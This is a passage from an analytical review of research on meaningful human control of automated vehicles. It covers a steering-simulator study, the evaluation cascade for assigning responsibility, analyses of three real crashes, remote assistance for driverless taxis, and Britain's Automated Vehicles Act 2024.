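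The dissertation nevertheless states that telemetry was "closely linked" to drivers' perceived control and understanding of the vehicle. None of the five predictions about perceived control held, nor did either of the two about understanding the vehicle. Telemetry was linked instead to whether the vehicle seemed to understand the driver. George and colleagues describe the results more accurately in their article, where they say that most of their metrics were not validated as indicators.

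Suryana also says that drivers' perceptions depended more on particular moments, such as a badly timed manoeuvre, than on averages over a whole trip. This is plausible, and participants described such moments in their written answers. But the results for reaction time and time to collision, the metrics tied to a particular moment, did not match the predictions, while the confirmed link used an average over the whole drive.

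### Comparing the two steering modes

Participants preferred shared control. They rated it about one point higher for control and safety. The differences between modes were somewhat smaller for trust, understanding the car and working together. There was no clear difference in how responsible they felt or in whether the car seemed to understand them.

Drivers also reacted faster in shared control, took over more often and used less force, as George and colleagues had predicted. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers measured it. In shared control, they counted a reaction or takeover from the moment the driver's force conflicted with the automation's, but in alternating control they counted it from the moment the driver's force made the automation give way. A tester comparing two designs should use the same definition for both, such as the moment the car starts to move away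 from the motorcycle.

The written answers help explain the ratings of responsibility. One participant felt less responsible in alternating control because they could leave the wheel alone, and another felt less responsible in shared control because the automation forced certain moves. Others felt less responsible on a straight road or in light traffic, which fits the Tesla drivers' accounts of quiet highways. However, each of these comments came from only one or two people, and the two coders who sorted the answers initially agreed on only 38 of 57 factors.

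### Feeling understood by a recording

The simulated car followed a path the researchers had recorded in advance. It had no information about what the driver wanted and could not adapt its path to their preferences, so, as George and colleagues point out, it never understood the driver. A high rating for "the car understood my intentions" could simply mean that the recorded path happened to suit that person, or that the wheel was easy to turn.

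At most, a rating like this measures drivers' acceptance of the car's behavior. That behavior can seem to fit a driver's reasons even if the car would have behaved the same way whatever those reasons were.

In alternating control, the car responded to its driver in one limited way, which was to stop steering when the driver turned the wheel. This is a response to the most proximal reason, "steer now", and drivers are right to value it. But a simple force threshold is enough to produce it, and the automation still steered towards the next motorcycle.

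George and colleagues conclude that designers may be able to make people feel understood by tuning the steering, without making the car any more adaptive. This is useful advice for improving comfort, but it is also a good reason not to accept such ratings as evidence of tracking, because a manufacturer could raise its score by making the steering softer. The researchers suggest that manufacturers could include such experimental results in safety cases. For now, that would make sense for showing that drivers can easily overrule the car, but not for showing that the car follows their reasons.

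An experiment could separate the two by giving two groups of drivers the same steering feel. For one group, the car would learn how much room each driver likes to leave when overtaking and adjust its path to match. Each driver in the other group would get a path adjusted for somebody else. If the first group felt more understood, the rating would measure responsiveness at least partly, but if both groups felt equally understood, it would not.

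### What telemetry can add

The dissertation concludes that telemetry is necessary but not sufficient for evaluating meaningful human control. Suryana argues that testers can infer tracking from telemetry when they examine particular interactions and combine the data with drivers' own accounts, but that assessing tracing requires more knowledge of the context and of how drivers see their role.

The experiment clearly supports the second half of that conclusion, since the telemetry did not predict how responsible drivers felt. (The p-value for the slope between takeovers and responsibility is suspiciously high for the slope's size. It is perhaps a misprint for 0.09, but even that would not be significant.) The weaknesses of the interviews support the need for telemetry better than the experiment does. For example, when a Tesla driver says the car braked for nothing, only a recording can show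 whether something was there.

Inferring tracking from steering data is harder than the dissertation suggests. Conflict shows that the driver and the automation were steering in different directions, but not which direction was better justified. In the simulator, the driver was always right because the automation was heading for a motorcycle. On a real road, the driver may be the one drifting towards a motorcycle in the blind spot, and the automation would then be right to resist. The absence of conflict is no better as evidence, because a driver who has fallen asleep never resists the automation's steering. A tester would also need a record of the surrounding traffic to work out which reasons applied at the time.

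The participants and test conditions also limit what the study can show. The participants were young, worked or studied at a university, and mostly had little experience of automated cars. Nobody could get hurt, and they drove for only about 14 minutes in the main trials, with a failure in every automated drive. A study like this can show that the method is workable and suggest which links deserve a larger study, but it can't show how a 60-year-old commuter behaves after a year without a failure, which is when the Tesla drivers' attention seemed to slip. George and colleagues acknowledge much the same limits and present their results as preliminary evidence for the method, not as findings about drivers in general.

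A larger study could also sort drivers' takeovers by whether they were needed, as Verhagen and colleagues suggest for human interventions in the firefighting research. If the robot makes a morally sensitive decision that it should have left to the person, intervening is a hit and not intervening is a miss. Intervening when the decision was not sensitive is a false alarm. George and colleagues counted all takeovers together, so a driver who saved a motorcyclist and one who grabbed the wheel on an empty road could get the same number. Many false alarms would suggest that drivers don't understand the car or dislike how it drives. Many misses would mean that they could not control it when it mattered, even if they said they felt in control.

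## Whether a person can answer for what the vehicle does

The Tesla drivers who talked about responsibility generally accepted it, but accepting responsibility does not give a driver the knowledge or time to prevent a crash. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that everyone from designers to drivers must be technically and psychologically capable of their tasks and aware of their responsibility. Assessing tracing therefore means examining what people know and can do, and whether it is reasonable to expect that knowledge and ability of them.

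### The evaluation cascade

The main tool for assessing whether a person can answer for what the vehicle does is a table called the evaluation cascade. Santoni de Sio and colleagues took it from earlier Delft work, probably *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019). An assessor lists the people who might answer for the vehicle, such as the driver and the designers, and scores each from 0 to 5 on every row.

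| Row | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| A. Operational control | Who or what is steering, accelerating and braking? |
| B. Human involvement | Is a person involved, and at what point? |
| C. Understanding | Can that person understand the system and use it properly? |
| D. Moral awareness | Does that person understand their moral responsibility for what the system does? |

For each row, the assessor keeps the highest score that anyone achieved. The assessor then works down the table, carrying forward the lower of each row's score and the result from the row above. The result after row D is the final score, which therefore equals the lowest row score.

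Santoni de Sio and colleagues report one worked case, a car that either a human or the software can drive:

| Row | Reported score | Result carried down |
|---|---|---|
| A. Operational control | 5 | 5 |
| B. Human involvement | 4 | 4 |
| C. Understanding | 2 | 2 |
| D. Moral awareness | 2 | 2 |

The car scores 2 out of 5, the lowest of its individual scores. It was easy to establish that something was driving and that a person was involved, but nobody understood the system or their own responsibility very well. Using the lowest score fits the theory, because a driver's attention cannot make up for a lack of understanding.

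The published numbers don't show whether the 2 for moral awareness is the row's own score or the result carried down. If it is the result carried down, it would be 2 even if the driver's awareness deserved a 5, and better training on the system might be enough to raise the final score to 4. If it is the row's own score, that training would not raise the final score until awareness improved too.

Verhagen and colleagues give the example of an overloaded operator with results of 3, 3, 0 and 0 and an inexperienced one with 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator has the lower final score but may be easier to help, because their only problem is that they cannot interact with the robot in time, while the inexperienced operator is weak in three respects. The five experts they consulted about firefighting robots wanted to see every score because the final score alone does not show this difference.

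Row A is less useful than it looks. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that the highest score among the humans counts, but in their worked example the score of 5 belongs to the driving software. If only humans counted, a driverless car would get 0 in row A and therefore 0 overall, however well its engineers understood it. That would contradict the theory that people can control a vehicle without operating it. If the software also counts, as it does in Verhagen and colleagues' version, almost any moving car gets a high score and the row makes no difference to the overall score.

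### What a driver has to know

To score row C, an assessor needs some idea of what there is to understand. Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) tried to count it in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, using three categories from the engineer Jens Rasmussen: skills, which people perform without conscious attention; rules, which they recall and follow; and knowledge, which they use to work out how to respond to an unfamiliar situation.

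They started with a newly licensed European driver in an ordinary car. They took the skills from a European working group's list for driving tests, the rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and the knowledge mostly from advanced driving courses. They then worked out what each level of automation adds or removes.

| What the driver needs | No automation (Level 0) | Partial automation (Level 2) |
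|---|---|---|
| Skills | 128 | 114 |
| Rules | 254 | 250 |
| Knowledge | 65 | 81 |
| Total | 447 | 445 |

Partial automation takes over most of the physical work of driving but barely shortens the list of things a driver must be able to do. It replaces 14 skills and 4 rules with 16 items of the most demanding kind. At Level 3, the number of skills ranges from 43 to 114, because the driver may have to take back the whole driving task. Heikoop and colleagues add that by then a driver's skills may have faded so much that using them takes conscious thought.

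The totals are only a rough guide, since checking the oil counts for as much as braking. They also describe what drivers need rather than what they have. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who said that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure buyers understand their cars' assistance features. The examiners did not think training was the answer, because supervising software well takes extensive practice and a temperament that not everyone has. They wanted car makers to stop relying on such supervision.

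An assessor can also measure understanding directly. One of Verhagen and colleagues' experts suggested asking an operator to predict what the robot will do in a given situation, then letting the robot act. For the cyclist scene, an assessor could pause a simulation as the car approaches the bicycle from behind and ask the driver whether the car will pass. The assessor could then repeat the question with a dashed line or an oncoming lorry. A driver who is usually wrong should get a low score in row C, however confident they feel.

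### Three crashes

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, looked for the same weaknesses in three real crashes.

| Crash | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, May 2016: a Tesla hits a lorry's trailer and its driver dies | Its sensors did not detect the trailer | Took no detectable action |
| Arizona, March 2018: an Uber test car kills a pedestrian | Detected the pedestrian 6 seconds before impact and the need to brake 1.3 seconds before, but emergency braking was disabled | Was distracted and reacted less than a second before impact |
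| California, May 2018: a Tesla hits a parked police car | May have followed unclear road markings | Unknown |

Calvert and colleagues first considered the drivers. A driver should be able to see that failing to supervise the car could make them responsible for an accident, so the drivers probably met the requirement of moral awareness. But research consistently finds that people who only monitor a machine lose track of the situation and react slowly. Calvert and colleagues therefore doubted that the drivers could judge either the car's abilities or their own.

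The designers had the opposite problem. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had described the same split. The designers knew the software's limits, but their companies used the warnings in the manuals to shield themselves from blame. Calvert and colleagues take this as a sign that the designers did not fully see themselves as responsible. The researchers call the result a gap in control. Asking only who was operating the car would not reveal the gap, because on paper either the software or the driver always was.

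This diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers relied on early official reports for two of the crashes and on media reports for the third. They inferred the drivers' abilities from studies of other people, and the designers' attitudes from warnings that lawyers may have written. They also looked only at crashes, so they could not count the times when a driver did step in. Three cases can show that such a gap is possible, but they do not support the researchers' wider conclusion that it applies to cars from Level 1 to Level 3 in general.

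The Uber crash may have been easier to trace to particular people than the analysis suggests. Somebody decided that the test car should neither brake hard by itself in an emergency nor alert the driver. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites measurements in which drivers needed 2 to 26 seconds to take over from an automated car. Those takeovers were not urgent, and people react faster in an emergency, but 1.3 seconds without an alert is very little time. An investigator should ask who made those two decisions and whether they knew how little time the driver would have. The crash analysis does not address this because it treats "the designers" as a single group.

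### When one person knows and another is responsible

The crashes also expose a fault in the cascade. Suppose an assessor gives the driver and the designers the following scores, which are invented but fit the crash analysis:

| Row | Driver | Designers | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C. Understanding | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| D. Moral awareness | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Lower of the two | 1 | 1 | |

The cascade uses the last column. With 5 for operational control and 4 for human involvement, the car gets a final score of 4 out of 5, even though the crash analysis calls this same situation a gap. One row reflects the designers' understanding and the other the driver's sense of responsibility, so the table doesn't show that nobody has both. Yet Santoni de Sio and colleagues say in the same paper that tracing needs at least one person who has both.

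To fix this, the assessor should change the order of the calculation by first finding each person's lowest score and then taking the highest of these, which here is 1. This method never gives a higher score than the original, and the two give the same score whenever one person scores highest in every row.

### A taxi with nobody at the wheel

A driverless taxi has no driver to score, so the assessor has to consider people further from the vehicle. Calvert, Johnsen and George mention designers and control-centre staff. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, adds regulators and the people who certify a system.

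Remote assistants usually have a much smaller role than the driver they seem to replace. Waymo says that its assistants answer queries sent by the car but do not steer it, and that the software can reject their advice. Suppose such a taxi follows the cyclist for ten minutes on the road with solid lines. The software registers no uncertainty, so it sends no query, and the assistant never learns about the cyclist. Remote assistance catches situations in which the software is uncertain, so it misses behaviour like this, which seems unreasonable but about which the software is certain.

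An assessor might start with guesses like these and then check each one:

| Candidate | Involvement in the ten minutes | Understanding | Moral awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant | None unless the car asks | Probably limited to the questions the car sends | For their own answers |
| Engineers | Wrote the rule about solid lines or chose the training data | Good for the parts they built | Weak if they see the rule as a technical setting |
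| Manager who approved the software | Accepted how it behaves around cyclists | Depends on what the test reports cover | Probably strong for crashes, less so for discomfort |
| Passenger | Chose the destination | Little | No reason to have any |

The manager is the most promising candidate to answer for what the vehicle does, provided that the test reports mention cases where a taxi follows a cyclist for a long time. If the reports list only collisions, the manager has approved that behaviour without knowing about it.

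Software that learns from data makes this harder, because there may be no written rule about solid lines and so no engineer who wrote it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that it is unfair to blame people for a learning machine they can neither predict nor control. But a manager could answer for the taxi without predicting every manoeuvre. It would be enough to know, for example, that the taxi stays behind a cyclist for more than a minute in about a third of its encounters with cyclists, and to have decided that this is acceptable. An assessor could ask the manager to estimate several such figures and compare the answers with the company's records.

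When the car does ask for help, whether the assistant can give it depends on how many other cars are asking. Suppose one assistant looks after 40 taxis, each taxi asks a question every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The assistant then has ten minutes of work an hour. If a power cut darkens the traffic lights and every taxi asks a question every three minutes, the assistant has 400 minutes of work an hour, enough for nearly seven people. These numbers are invented, but something similar happened to Waymo in San Francisco in December 2025, when so many cars asked for confirmation at dark signals that the replies came late.

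The same assistant could therefore deserve a 4 for understanding and using the system on a quiet afternoon and a 0 during a power cut. Verhagen and colleagues' five experts all thought that a robot is not under meaningful human control when an overloaded operator fails to step in. One pointed out that the operator then has more responsibility than capacity. In a taxi company, the assessor should trace the late replies to whoever decided how many assistants to employ and how often the cars should request help.

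### Being liable without understanding

The law can hold a person or company responsible for a vehicle whether or not they meet the conditions of tracing. After the Arizona crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the test driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The plea had some basis, because the driver was distracted. But if Calvert and colleagues are right that people monitor machines badly, the law held responsible someone who was poorly placed to monitor the vehicle. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the human absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system.

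Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 reduces that risk. It makes an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. A person in the vehicle who could take over is generally immune from prosecution for how it drove itself. For journeys without such a person, the Act allows for licensed operators, who must detect and deal with problems on the way. Once the Act is fully in force, it should usually be clear which company has to answer to the regulator.

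A company can have this legal role even if none of its employees understands why its taxis stay behind cyclists. The Act requires a company in this role to be able to meet its obligations, and a regulator could use that requirement to ask who in the company has the necessary knowledge. But the obligations concern safe and legal driving, and a taxi that stays behind a cyclist is driving safely and legally.

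Santoni de Sio and colleagues distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap, and naming a liable company doesn't close all of them. A gap can arise when nobody deserves the blame, when nobody involved can explain what happened, when no public official can explain it to citizens, or when nobody recognised their duty beforehand and was able to carry it out. A company may promptly pay an injured cyclist without explaining the collision or doing anything to prevent the next one. The researchers say that moral and legal responsibility often overlap, but never completely.

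Good tracing does not make a car reasonable either. If the engineer who wrote the rule about solid lines understood what it would mean for cyclists, recorded the decision and accepted responsibility for it, the taxi would deserve a high score for tracing, but the cyclist would still have a car close behind for ten minutes. One of Verhagen and colleagues' experts said that a system can be under meaningful human control "and show very questionable outcomes". Tracing is still useful in such a case because it gives the cyclist someone to complain to who can change the rule.

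### How far to trust the scores

The scores in the cascade are judgements, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues do not report whether two assessors would give the same ones. A psychologist who has read the research on monitoring might give a driver's understanding a 2, while an engineer who has read the manual might give it a 4. Testers could at least have several people score the same case independently and publish how far they disagree.

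Verhagen and colleagues' experts considered the cascade valuable and knew of no better way to quantify tracing, but they opposed setting a pass mark. They wanted developers to aim for the highest score possible and assessors to use the scores as an aid to judgement. That is sensible advice for developers, but a regulator can't use "as high as possible" to decide whether a particular taxi service may operate.

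Concrete requirements would work better than a minimum score. A regulator could pick ten manoeuvres from a taxi's records and give the company a week to name the person who approved each kind of behaviour and produce the record of that decision. The regulator could then test whether those people can predict what the taxi does in similar scenes. A company could still appoint someone to take the blame, but that person would have to understand the software well enough to pass the test.

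### Sharing responsibility

It may seem unrealistic to look for one person who understands a modern car and can answer for it. George and colleagues note that government, regulators, manufacturers and the driver may share control and responsibility. Santoni de Sio and colleagues also allow several people to control the same system, each meeting the conditions to a different extent, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow a group to meet the tracing condition together. On this view, requiring a single person to meet both conditions is too strict, and combining different people's scores, as the original cascade does, may be right.

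An assessor should treat two people as a group and combine their scores only if what one of them knows reaches the other in time to affect a decision. The engineers and the release manager of a taxi company can form such a group if the engineers tell the manager what the software does around cyclists and the manager can order a change. A Tesla driver and Tesla's engineers hardly form one, because the engineers' knowledge reaches the driver mainly through a manual and the driver cannot change the software.

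It also helps to score each decision separately instead of looking for one person to answer for the whole car. In the San Francisco power cut, people decided that cars should sometimes ask for confirmation at dark signals, how many assistants to have on duty, and how to reply to each request. Different people can answer for these decisions without leaving a gap in responsibility, as long as each of them understood their own decision and how it depended on the others. The assistants may have answered every request correctly. The failure is more likely to lie in how the first two decisions fit together. The people who wrote the rule for dark signals may have assumed that someone would always be free to reply, and the people who planned the shifts may not have known that a power cut could make hundreds of cars ask at once.
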